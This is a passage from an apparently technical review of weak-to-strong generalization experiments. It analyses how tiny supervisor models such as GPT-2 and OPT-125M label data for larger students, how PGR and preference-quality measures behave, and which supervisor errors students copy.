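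Most of EleutherAI's other changes to the training didn't help:

- They relabelled the data with the student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy on the result, then did the same again.
- They penalised the student for uncertain predictions, or trained it only on examples where it was still unsure.
- They fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activations and used them to replace the student, to remove the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious, or to relabel the whole training set.

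None of these changes consistently beat the basic procedure, and the classifiers did badly on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that basic weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. Alternatively, the changes may have fallen short because they all use the student's own predictions or activations to determine which labels are reliable, so none can correct an error that the student and supervisor share.

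In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, with Pythia-410M as the student. They mainly studied whether fairness, robustness and privacy transfer from supervisor to student, and found that with naive finetuning these properties transferred only to a limited extent.

### Similarity between student and supervisor

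A student model can't learn much from a supervisor that already gives the same answers it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity of two models before training predicts how much the student will improve. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of OpenAI's text tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. None of the supervisors was as small as GPT-2.

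Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a supervisor is right on 65% of yes-or-no items and a student on 75%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5% of the items. If they agree on 70% instead, their similarity is 12.5/42.5, or about 0.29. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their rounded answers, so two models at 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly identical.

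Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation was −0.85, which would mean that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement. But much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. If a supervisor is far more accurate than the untrained student, the two will disagree often and the student will have a lot to learn. After Goel and colleagues controlled for this difference, the correlation fell to −0.35, with similarity accounting for about 12% of the remaining variation.

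This relationship can't hold for a supervisor with near-chance accuracy. A model that guesses at random has a similarity of about zero with any student, so the correlation would predict a large improvement, but the student can't learn anything from random labels. Low similarity helps only if the supervisor is right about things the student gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge by sorting the test items according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. The trained students were correct on 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. They were correct on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it could be luck, because random guessing on those yes-or-no items would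 get about half of them right.

### Comparing the student with its untrained self

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the "weak" supervisors were initially more accurate than the untrained students, averaging 79.2% against 75.1%. Training on the weak labels raised the students' average by 7.4 points to 82.5%, which was 3.3 points above their supervisors' average. The ceiling was 86.3%.

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue that only the second comparison matters. They say weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student does better than the same model without weak supervision. They also say that Burns and colleagues left this comparison out, but that claim is too strong, because the original paper reports zero-shot results.

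The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the supervisors ranged from a small Gemma model to three models with 7 billion parameters. The tasks required written answers instead of a yes or no. In mathematics, where the supervisors had first trained on correct solutions, naive finetuning kept the students' accuracy close to that of their supervisors. Finetuning with any of the three supervisors did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either of two problem sets, and often made it substantially worse.

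In another task, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to talk like a pirate from weaker models that made factual errors, but its answers got worse. It could list words that rhyme with "instruct" before finetuning, but afterward it only replied in pirate speech that it would be instructing the user to find rhymes.

These results may not carry over to classification, because a yes-or-no label doesn't show the student how carefully to reason or how much to say, as a written answer does. The students in Goel and colleagues' classification tasks did perform better than before training, at least on average and with supervisors of a billion parameters or more. Checking whether this holds for GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B would require Qwen-14B's zero-shot accuracy on SciQ. If that is above 77.9%, training on GPT-2's labels lowered Qwen-14B's accuracy, even though it still scored 13 points higher than GPT-2.

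### Narrow gaps, weak students and weak labels

For GPT-2-medium, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 4.9 points, so even closing it completely would have been a small gain. Recovering 46% of the gap, as Qwen-14B did, would have meant a gain of 2.3 points. The actual gain was 1.8 points lower, a difference of little more than one standard error. The narrow gap therefore explains most of the difference between the two students, and the run is too noisy to show whether GPT-2-medium was also worse at avoiding its supervisor's mistakes.

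Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, give better evidence on students within the GPT-2 family. They kept GPT-2 as the supervisor and used GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL as students on four text datasets, with ten training runs for each. Every student had a lower test loss than GPT-2, and the loss fell as the student grew. On every dataset except BoolQ, accuracy never fell as the student grew. So a small student can improve on GPT-2, at least in how well its probabilities fit the true labels. Unlike in naive finetuning, however, they trained only new output layers on top of frozen models, and their objective reversed the usual roles of student and supervisor in the loss.

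A student with many more parameters doesn't always have a much higher ceiling. In one test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 66.3%, while the ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B, a model about 14 times as large, was 70.8%. Six of the eight training methods produced gains of only 0.8 to 1.5 points. A larger student isn't always more capable, either. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 6.9-billion-parameter model taken from early in its pretraining failed to beat a 1-billion-parameter supervisor on preference data.

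Qwen-14B had 25 points to recover on BoolQ and had learned from GPT-2 on SciQ, so neither a narrow gap nor a weak student can explain the BoolQ result. The remaining explanations are the labels themselves and the way their errors interact with what the student knows. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simplified linear student that supervisors with the same average error can lead to very different results, depending on which errors the student can absorb.

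BoolQ may also have a simpler problem, because about 62% of its questions have the answer "yes". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes balancing the two classes only for multiple-choice datasets, so the BoolQ test may have kept its natural proportions. If it did, GPT-2's 64.9% was only about 3 points better than answering "yes" to everything, and GPT-2 was close to a chance-level supervisor on this task despite scoring about the same as on SciQ. Three of the other training methods tested on the same labels produced students with accuracies between 61% and 63%, about what a constant "yes" would score. Counting how often GPT-2 and its students answered "yes" would show whether they gave that answer to nearly every question.

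## Tiny models as judges of preferences

OpenAI's students recovered only about a tenth of the gap in reward modelling, but other preference experiments with tiny supervisors have had much better results. Larger chat models trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter model did about as well as those trained on human labels. On one popular dataset, a 70-million-parameter model picks the preferred response 92% of the time. These results are compatible because some of the datasets are far easier than others, and because some researchers score the student's judgements while others score the responses it writes.

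### Tiny supervisors that are already accurate

CAI-Harmless is a dataset of single-turn requests, each with two responses, one marked as preferable because it is less harmful. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on this dataset. They used the usual three-way split, with 4,000 random pairs in each part. As in OpenAI's reward modelling, each model scores one response at a time, and the difference between the two scores in a pair gives the soft label.

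After finetuning on true labels, GPT-2 scored 90.95% and Pythia-70M scored 92.45%. Both scores are far above chance and leave little room for a larger model to do better. Even a perfect score would be only about 9 points above GPT-2 and 7.5 points above Pythia-70M. If the ceiling were a more realistic 95%, recovering a tenth of the gap above GPT-2 would be a gain of 0.4 points, less than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 4,000 pairs.

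For any given student, accuracy rose with the size of the supervisor in both families. This finding is limited because the supervisors' labels ranged only from about 91% right to somewhat better, so no supervisor was close to guessing. Even in this range, training GPT-2-XL for more epochs on GPT-2's labels left it less accurate than GPT-2.

The small models were also well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. The average mismatch was 4.9 percentage points for Pythia-70M and 4.2 for GPT-2, and larger models tended to be less well calibrated. So these supervisors' soft labels carry usable information about which labels to trust.

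The dataset's origin may explain why it is so easy. Yao and colleagues describe the preferences as human, but they cite as their source Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, subtitled "Harmlessness from AI Feedback". If a language model following written principles produced the labels, they would probably be more consistent than the judgements of many people, and a small model could learn the pattern from a few thousand examples.

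### Reverse and forward KL

In a second study, Yao and colleagues asked whether a different training loss would make students less prone to copy the supervisor's mistakes. They used CAI-Harmless again, along with single-turn conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. The losses are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With q as the supervisor's probability that a response is the better one and p as the student's, the losses are

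forward KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

reverse KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Forward KL differs from ordinary cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so training on it is equivalent to naive finetuning. Both losses are smallest when p equals q, so the choice matters only because real students fit some labels better than others.

The usual explanation is that forward KL makes the student cover everything the supervisor considers possible, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the supervisor's most confident predictions. With only two answers, the difference comes down to how hard each label pulls on the student. Let s be the difference between the student's two scores, and t the same difference for the supervisor. The slope of each loss with respect to s is

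forward: p − q

reverse: p(1 − p)(s − t)

The table gives the size of this pull for four invented cases in which the supervisor leans towards the other response.

| Student's p | Supervisor's q | Forward pull | Reverse pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

An undecided student learns more from a confident label under reverse KL than under forward KL. A student that is already confident changes much less, particularly when the supervisor is unsure. This is useful if the supervisor's confident labels are mostly right, as they seem to be on CAI-Harmless. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise. The second row of the table suggests that this could happen because an undecided student moves further in the wrong direction when the supervisor is confidently wrong.

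Four GPT-2 sizes give six pairs of a smaller supervisor and a larger student, and testing each pair on two datasets gives 12 settings. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12. With either reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy, the student matched or beat its supervisor in 10 of the 12. On both datasets, accuracy rose with supervisor size and, for a fixed supervisor, with student size.

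With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings, about what chance would give. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors are stronger and leave less noise for reverse KL to filter out. This is plausible, but it also means that the reverse losses' wins in every GPT-2 setting are weaker evidence than they seem. The 12 settings share test pairs and supervisors, so they are not independent trials.

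Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps p and q in the standard loss, did at least as well as the standard loss in 10 of the 12 GPT-2 settings. Its slope, unlike that of reverse KL, is −p(1 − p)t, so a label on which the supervisor is undecided has no effect. Every other label pushes the student towards full confidence in the supervisor's choice, more strongly when the supervisor is more confident. Adding the auxiliary confidence loss helped slightly with GPT-2 on CAI-Harmless, and combining it with reverse cross-entropy gave better results than combining it with the standard loss.

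### OPT-125M in place of human raters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained students to write responses rather than score them. Their supervisor was OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's open OPT family, and their main dataset was HH-RLHF. They trained the supervisor on human labels for one part of the data, then had it label the rest.

They trained both models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. A model trained this way can still act as a judge. Its implied reward for a response y to a prompt x is

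r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model after preference training, π₀ is the same model before it, and β is a constant. A response gets a high reward if preference training made it more likely. OPT-125M's label for each pair was whichever response had the higher reward, so these were hard labels.

OPT-125M's labels agreed with the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li then finetuned larger OPT models on the responses that OPT-125M preferred and applied DPO with its labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on human labels for the same pairs. They scored each student's responses to test prompts with a larger reward model built on Mistral-7B, and they call this score the gold reward.

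Student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well with OPT-125M's labels as with human labels, or better. The most informative results are for the 1.3-billion-parameter student, which had a gold reward of about 2.2 before any finetuning.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
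| OPT-125M, only pairs where it agrees with people | 100% | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only pairs where it disagrees | 0% | 4.01 |
| Random 39.4% of pairs, all flipped | 0% | 1.53 |

OPT-125M's labels and the randomly flipped labels match human preferences equally often, but the student did far better with OPT-125M's. This is because OPT-125M's errors are concentrated on pairs where the two responses are about equally good, so a wrong label does little harm. Where its label matched the human one, the preferred response had an average gold reward 2.27 higher than the other. Where the labels differed, the response OPT-125M chose was only 0.36 lower on average.

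On average, the response people preferred had a gold reward 1.52 higher than the one they rejected. With OPT-125M's labels, the difference was 1.23, or about 80% as large. Flipping people's labels at random, as often as OPT-125M disagreed with them, would leave only about 20% of the original difference, because each flipped pair cancels a correct one.

GPT-4 also had trouble with the pairs on which OPT-125M disagreed with people. Tao and Li took 100 of these pairs and 100 on which OPT-125M agreed with people, and asked GPT-4 ten times which response in each pair was better. The more popular answer got an average of 66% of the votes in the first group and 84% in the second. Answering by coin flip would give an average of about 62%, so GPT-4 was close to having no stable preference in the first group.

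Over five random splits of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter student averaged 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels. This difference could easily be noise, since the reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.36. With Mistral-7B as the student, the advantage over human labels was larger, at 7.90 against 7.19. Two other small supervisors, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, gave 7.27 and 8.01 with the same student, so the result doesn't depend on anything specific to OPT.

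A larger supervisor barely helped. The 1.3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B. In some cases it did worse with labels from GPT-4, which was prompted and had no training on this dataset.

### Whether response quality measures the same thing as PGR

PGR compares a supervisor, a student and a ceiling on one scale. In Tao and Li's experiment, the supervisor labels pairs and the student writes responses, so their main results compare the student only with a version of itself trained on human labels, which serves as the ceiling. If that were an ordinary ceiling, the student's PGR would be around 100%. OpenAI measured whether the student became a better judge than its supervisor, but Tao and Li's result doesn't establish that their student became a better judge than OPT-125M. After DPO, a student could write good responses while agreeing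 with people on no more pairs than its supervisor does.

Part of the students' success comes from the text of the responses they trained on rather than from the supervisor's judgement. Before DPO, the students learned to imitate the responses that the labels marked as preferred. Imitating reasonable responses probably explains much of why a student trained only on the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted people still rose from 2.2 to 4.01. The responses it imitated had an average gold reward of 5.17, well above that of the student's own responses before finetuning.

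The gold reward is also only a stand-in for human opinion. If the reward model and OPT-125M share a bias that people lack, the score will favour students trained on OPT-125M's labels. Two other reward models gave the same overall result, which makes this less likely, although all three could share a bias. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts and preferred those from the OPT-125M-trained students about half the time. The standard error was 5 points, so either kind of label could still have a modest advantage.

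Tao and Li argue that accuracy on human preferences is a poor measure because the preferences are too unreliable. They point out that when OPT-125M disagreed with people, the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of cases. That is a fair reason to doubt individual labels, but it also means the human choice scored higher in the other 55.7%, so by Tao and Li's own measure the human labels were still slightly better on disputed pairs.

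### How accurate OPT-125M's labels can be

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trained OPT-125M as an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score, and compared it with the DPO approach. The method made more difference than the model's size.

| Test data | OPT-125M, imitation then DPO | OPT-125M, reward model | Qwen2.5-0.5B, reward model |
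|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 56.3% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 55.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| HH-RLHF, both | 52.1% | 63.8% | 63.2% |

The same 125-million-parameter model supervises at near-chance accuracy with one training method and moderately well with the other. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with four times as many parameters, is no better. None of these models comes near the 92% that the smaller Pythia-70M reached on CAI-Harmless, although the harmless part of HH-RLHF covers much the same subject.

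The 52.1% is lower than Tao and Li's 60.6%, possibly because the two teams measured the model's preferences differently. Afzali and colleagues say they counted the response with the higher probability as the preferred one. This favours short responses, because every extra word lowers a response's probability. Tao and Li's formula compares the probability with its value before preference training, which removes most of that effect.

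Afzali and colleagues then weighted each pair in the student's loss by the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor gives its preferred response a probability of q, the weight is

C = 2(q − 0.5)

A label with probability 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with probability 0.55 gets 0.1. This fits Tao and Li's finding about where the errors are, since the low-weight pairs are mostly those whose responses are hard to tell apart. Weighting also worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of labels.

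The table shows results for OPT students supervised by OPT-125M. The supervisor learned from 30% of the human labels, and the students trained on the remaining 70% of the pairs. The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rates the student's response after preference training above its response before training, so 50% means no improvement. TL;DR is a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

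| Data | Student | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 71.5% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 2.7B | 55.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 6.7B | 56.1% | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 13B | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| TL;DR | 1.3B | 53.7% | 44.7% | 59.5% |
| TL;DR | 2.7B | 52.6% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| TL;DR | 6.7B | 57.5% | 50.2% | 57.7% |
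| TL;DR | 13B | 57.0% | 53.5% | 56.6% |

Confidence-weighted labels beat human labels in six of the eight rows. Tao and Li's method did worse than human labels for every student on TL;DR, where they had found the opposite. One of those students got worse during preference training.

The last two columns differ in more than the weighting, because the weighted labels also come from the more accurate reward-model version of OPT-125M. A separate comparison with Qwen models comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. In that comparison, a gentler scheme that gives even an undecided label half the weight of a certain one scored 1.7 to 5.1 points lower than the formula above. So the weighting probably helps, though Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

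Their score also has a weakness, because each student starts by imitating the responses that its own labels mark as preferred. Students with different labels therefore have different starting points, and a poor one is easier to improve on. The score may also depend only weakly on the quality of the labels. On HH-RLHF, Tao and Li's method averaged 61.2% over the four students against 59.9% for human labels, even though the labels behind it supposedly agreed with people only 52.1% of the time. Either that figure understates how well the students' labels agreed with people, or labels little better than guessing can do as well as human ones on this measure.

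### Larger supervisors on the same kind of data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports the ordinary accuracy comparison that these response-quality experiments lack. Its supervisors, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, are about ten times the size of OPT-125M, and both students have 8 billion parameters. The results below are for naive finetuning on three helpfulness datasets, including the helpful part of HH-RLHF.

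| Models | Data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 32% |
| Llama | HH-RLHF, helpful | 69.47% | 72.60% | 72.64% | 99% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94% | 76.68% | 77.31% | 73% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | −88% |
| Qwen | HH-RLHF, helpful | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 173% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97% | 76.56% | 77.43% | −89% |

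The PGRs range from −89% to 173%, but no student is more than about 3 points from its supervisor. For Qwen on HH-RLHF, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.26 points, while the standard error of a single accuracy on that test set is about 0.9 points, so the 173% is meaningless. These supervisors are too good for PGR to be of much use, and a supervisor doesn't need many parameters to be that good on this kind of data.

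A billion-parameter model can be accurate on one set of helpfulness judgements and near chance on another. The Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74% on that dataset but only 53% on HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, barely better than guessing. On the same HH-RLHF pairs, its naive student scored 54.4%, and the ceiling, also trained on HelpSteer3, scored 61%. The student learned from HelpSteer3 labels that were about three-quarters correct, so its low score isn't evidence about learning from near-chance labels.

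*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also reports that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore come within about 5 points of OPT-125M's 64.2%. In the harmless part, the longer response is preferred in only 43% of pairs. A supervisor could therefore beat chance on either part by relying on little more than length, even if it had learned almost nothing about what makes a response helpful or harmless.

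The student's pretraining limits what any supervisor can teach it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracks the gain over hundreds of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during pretraining. The gain was absent early in pretraining and appeared later. It also rose as the student came to represent concepts as straight-line directions in its internal activations. The paper's preference experiments include a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, so they don't cover the tiny range either.

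*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* models the right answer as depending on a single direction in a space with d dimensions. The supervisor uses a different direction that overlaps with it. That overlap must stay above a fixed positive amount however large d becomes, which rules out a supervisor that is only guessing. A student with random starting weights has an overlap of roughly 1/√d with the right direction and makes no progress even with true labels. Pretraining places the student close enough to the right direction for weak labels to move it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops the improvement.

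### Why OpenAI's students gained so little

The results differ from those on CAI-Harmless because of how difficult the data is. On OpenAI's private comparisons, all of its models, from the smallest supervisor to the best ceiling, scored between 60% and 72%. Scores on HH-RLHF are similar. OPT-125M reached 64.2% on the helpful part, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with true labels reached 72.6%, although on a different split of the data. The smallest models already score above 90% on CAI-Harmless, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the labels are poor.

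Disagreement among human raters probably explains why even good models stop at around 72% on such data, but random disagreement doesn't change PGR. The Llama student recovered nearly the whole gap on HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, which human raters also labeled. Even with about 30 points of noise, that PGR is far above OpenAI's result.

It might matter that the Llama student was an "Instruct" model, which Meta had already trained to give good answers in conversation, while OpenAI's students had only been pretrained. This would fit the improvement that Burns and colleagues saw when they first trained students on the conversations themselves. Repeating the Llama experiment with the base versions of the same models would test this.

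The choice of measure is the most likely explanation for Tao and Li's result. Accuracy counts misranking two nearly equal responses as heavily as preferring a terrible response to a good one, but the first mistake hardly affects what a student learns to write. OPT-125M mostly made mistakes on nearly equal responses. OpenAI's smallest supervisors may have done the same, in which case their labels could have trained a good chat model even though the students' accuracy hardly improved.

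The two measures sometimes move together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the training methods that gave the most accurate reward models on UltraFeedback were also the best at picking the top response out of four. But those supervisors had a billion parameters, and picking a response is still a form of judging. Testing OPT-125M's students both as writers and as judges on held-out human preferences would show whether a student can write as well as one trained on human labels while recovering only a tenth of the gap as a judge.

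## Which supervisor errors the student copies

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Scattered errors tend to average out, as in the chess example, but a student can learn errors that follow a pattern and repeat them on new items.

Tao and Li's student models wrote better responses when trained on OPT-125M's labels than on randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, by contrast, random errors usually do less harm than a real model's.

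### How many errors students copy

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement on all three of their tasks. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so any agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must come from items that both models get wrong.

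Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of items and its student agrees with it on 85%. They can both be right on at most 70% of items, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes.

A student can share a supervisor's mistake without copying it, because some questions would mislead the larger model even if it had trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues found that students were 71.9% accurate on items that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, so they repeated about 28% of the errors they had the ability to avoid. These students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, which discourages copying, so naively finetuned students would probably repeat a larger share of these errors.

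Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. This trend was especially strong on items the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning on limited data.

This ought to favour tiny supervisors, which differ most in size from their students. But on chess and in reward modelling, agreement also fell as students got larger, and the extra disagreement did not raise PGR.

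### Students copy more as training goes on

In reward modelling, when supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single epoch. The student was probably learning the pattern behind the supervisor's errors and applying it to new comparisons. Memorising particular labels can't explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any comparison twice.

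The text tasks show a similar rise and fall, so stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised PGR by about 15 points on text and 5 in reward modelling. Those figures may slightly overstate the loss from training past that point, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

Early stopping based on the weak labels helped less because the student's agreement with them can keep rising after its accuracy has started to fall, as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes the same pattern in a simplified mathematical setting, where the gain appears early and accuracy later often settles at or below the supervisor's level.

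Yao and colleagues normally trained their students for one epoch on 4,000 pairs from CAI-Harmless in batches of 32, or 125 updates. To test longer training with very small supervisors, they increased the number of epochs, using GPT-2 to supervise the three larger GPT-2 models and Pythia-70M to supervise Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. Their calibration error also fell, because the small supervisors were better calibrated than the students and the students copied the supervisors' confidence as well as their mistakes.

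A perfect copy of GPT-2 would have matched its accuracy, so copying alone can't explain why GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate. EleutherAI distinguishes imitating a supervisor perfectly on new items from overfitting to individual training examples. GPT-2-XL may have done some of both after several passes over 4,000 pairs.

An accuracy near 91% on 4,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a small shortfall could be due to chance. The decline with additional epochs is more convincing because it appeared in both model families.

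### The same accuracy with different errors

Burns and colleagues first used much simpler students so that they could change the supervisor's errors while holding its accuracy fixed. They ran the SciQ science questions through a mid-sized model and saved its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisors and the student were all linear classifiers. Each supervisor could use only the first k numbers, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers zero weight.

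The supervisors trained on 10,000 items with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 with hard labels. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of label:

- **The supervisor's own labels.** Students barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right.
- **True labels with random flips.** The flips were as frequent as the supervisor's errors. Students became substantially more accurate than these labels.
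- **A supervisor's labels with random flips added.** The supervisor used the first 300 numbers. Students recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips.

In the third case, the students filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This may explain why, in another of the team's experiments, adding random noise to ordinary weak labels did not make the large language models more accurate. The noise made them worse at reproducing the supervisor, especially early in training, but it left the supervisor's pattern in the labels.

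The lack of gain in the first case doesn't come from using linear classifiers. They showed gains much like those from full finetuning in a separate experiment, where the supervisor used a small model's activations and the student used a large model's. In the SciQ experiment, by contrast, the student had every feature its supervisor used.

Burns and colleagues then finetuned language models on the usual text datasets with several artificial sets of labels. They made each set by flipping enough of the true labels to match a real supervisor's error rate.

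| Items with flipped labels | What a student would have to detect to copy the errors |
|---|---|
| Random items | nothing predicts them |
| Longest prompts | the length of the prompt |
| Shortest prompts | the length of the prompt |
| Items on which the ceiling model is least confident | which items are hard for a large model |
| Items that the ceiling model gets right most confidently | which items are easy for a large model |

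PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, even though they were equally accurate. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved for a while during training and then began to learn the errors. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster. When the errors were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, learning the correct labels but not the errors.

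Language models can easily detect prompt length. Once a student has learned to reverse its answer on long prompts, it also gets long test prompts wrong. If it learns the rule completely, its accuracy equals the labels' accuracy.

Of the two sets based on confidence, the one where the ceiling model is unsure should do less damage. A large model has less knowledge to lose on those items and would have missed some of them anyway. The other set flips the items that the ceiling model gets right most confidently, which gives the student wrong labels where its own knowledge is best. If the student learns those labels, it will miss the questions it would otherwise have found easiest.

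*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) similarly compares a real model's errors with random flips at the same rate, but with medical image classifiers as the students. The labeller was BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. Because it was larger than the students, this isn't a weak-to-strong experiment.

On microscope images of tissue, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an ROC AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower than students trained on randomly flipped labels. On photographs of skin, it was 0.08 to 0.20 lower, but on chest X-rays it was 0.03 to 0.04 higher. The X-ray task had 15 separate labels, and BiomedCLIP was in effect only distinguishing normal images from abnormal ones. That distinction still carried information about many diseases at once, which random flips destroyed.

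Random errors are therefore not always the less harmful kind. The harm depends on how much useful information the wrong labels preserve. OPT-125M's labels, whose errors mostly did little harm, are a similar exception.

**Consistent mistakes in arithmetic and algebra.** Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that just reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the wrong solutions contained random errors, but 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule.

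This supports the idea that models filter out errors they can't predict and keep those they can. However, models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for correct solutions, even against random errors. And in a different set of problems, where a false rule changed only the first multiplication, the 86-million-parameter model did favour the correct solution, giving it 55.6%. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model learns an error.

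### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

All of the artificial label sets change which items have wrong labels. Burns and colleagues also ran a test that kept a real supervisor's labels and changed only how easy they were to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's own, so the student could match the weak label by repeating a word from the prompt.

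| Training method | Average PGR, ordinary prompts | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With naive finetuning, the gain almost disappeared and, with an uncertainty of 0.003, is indistinguishable from zero. With the confidence loss, the uncertainty is 0.108, more than twice the average gain. The students still made real gains on several tasks, but not enough to establish a gain overall.

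The supervisor made the same errors in this test as before, and the student was the same pretrained model with the same knowledge of the task. The student's usual gain on text must therefore depend partly on the supervisor being hard to copy.

Burns and colleagues worry that weak-to-strong experiments could be too optimistic, because a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes. The students in their experiments may have been much less able to predict a small language model's answers.

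The test is an extreme case of that concern, though. A model can repeat a word from the prompt without understanding why the supervisor makes mistakes, and doing so wouldn't help on a prompt without the added sentence. Predicting a rater's mistakes from the question alone would be much harder to learn.

### A worked example at 55% accuracy

One example is a balanced yes-or-no task on which the supervisor is right 55% of the time and the student's ceiling is 90%. The supervisor gives hard labels, and its errors can be random, follow a fixed rule, or combine both.

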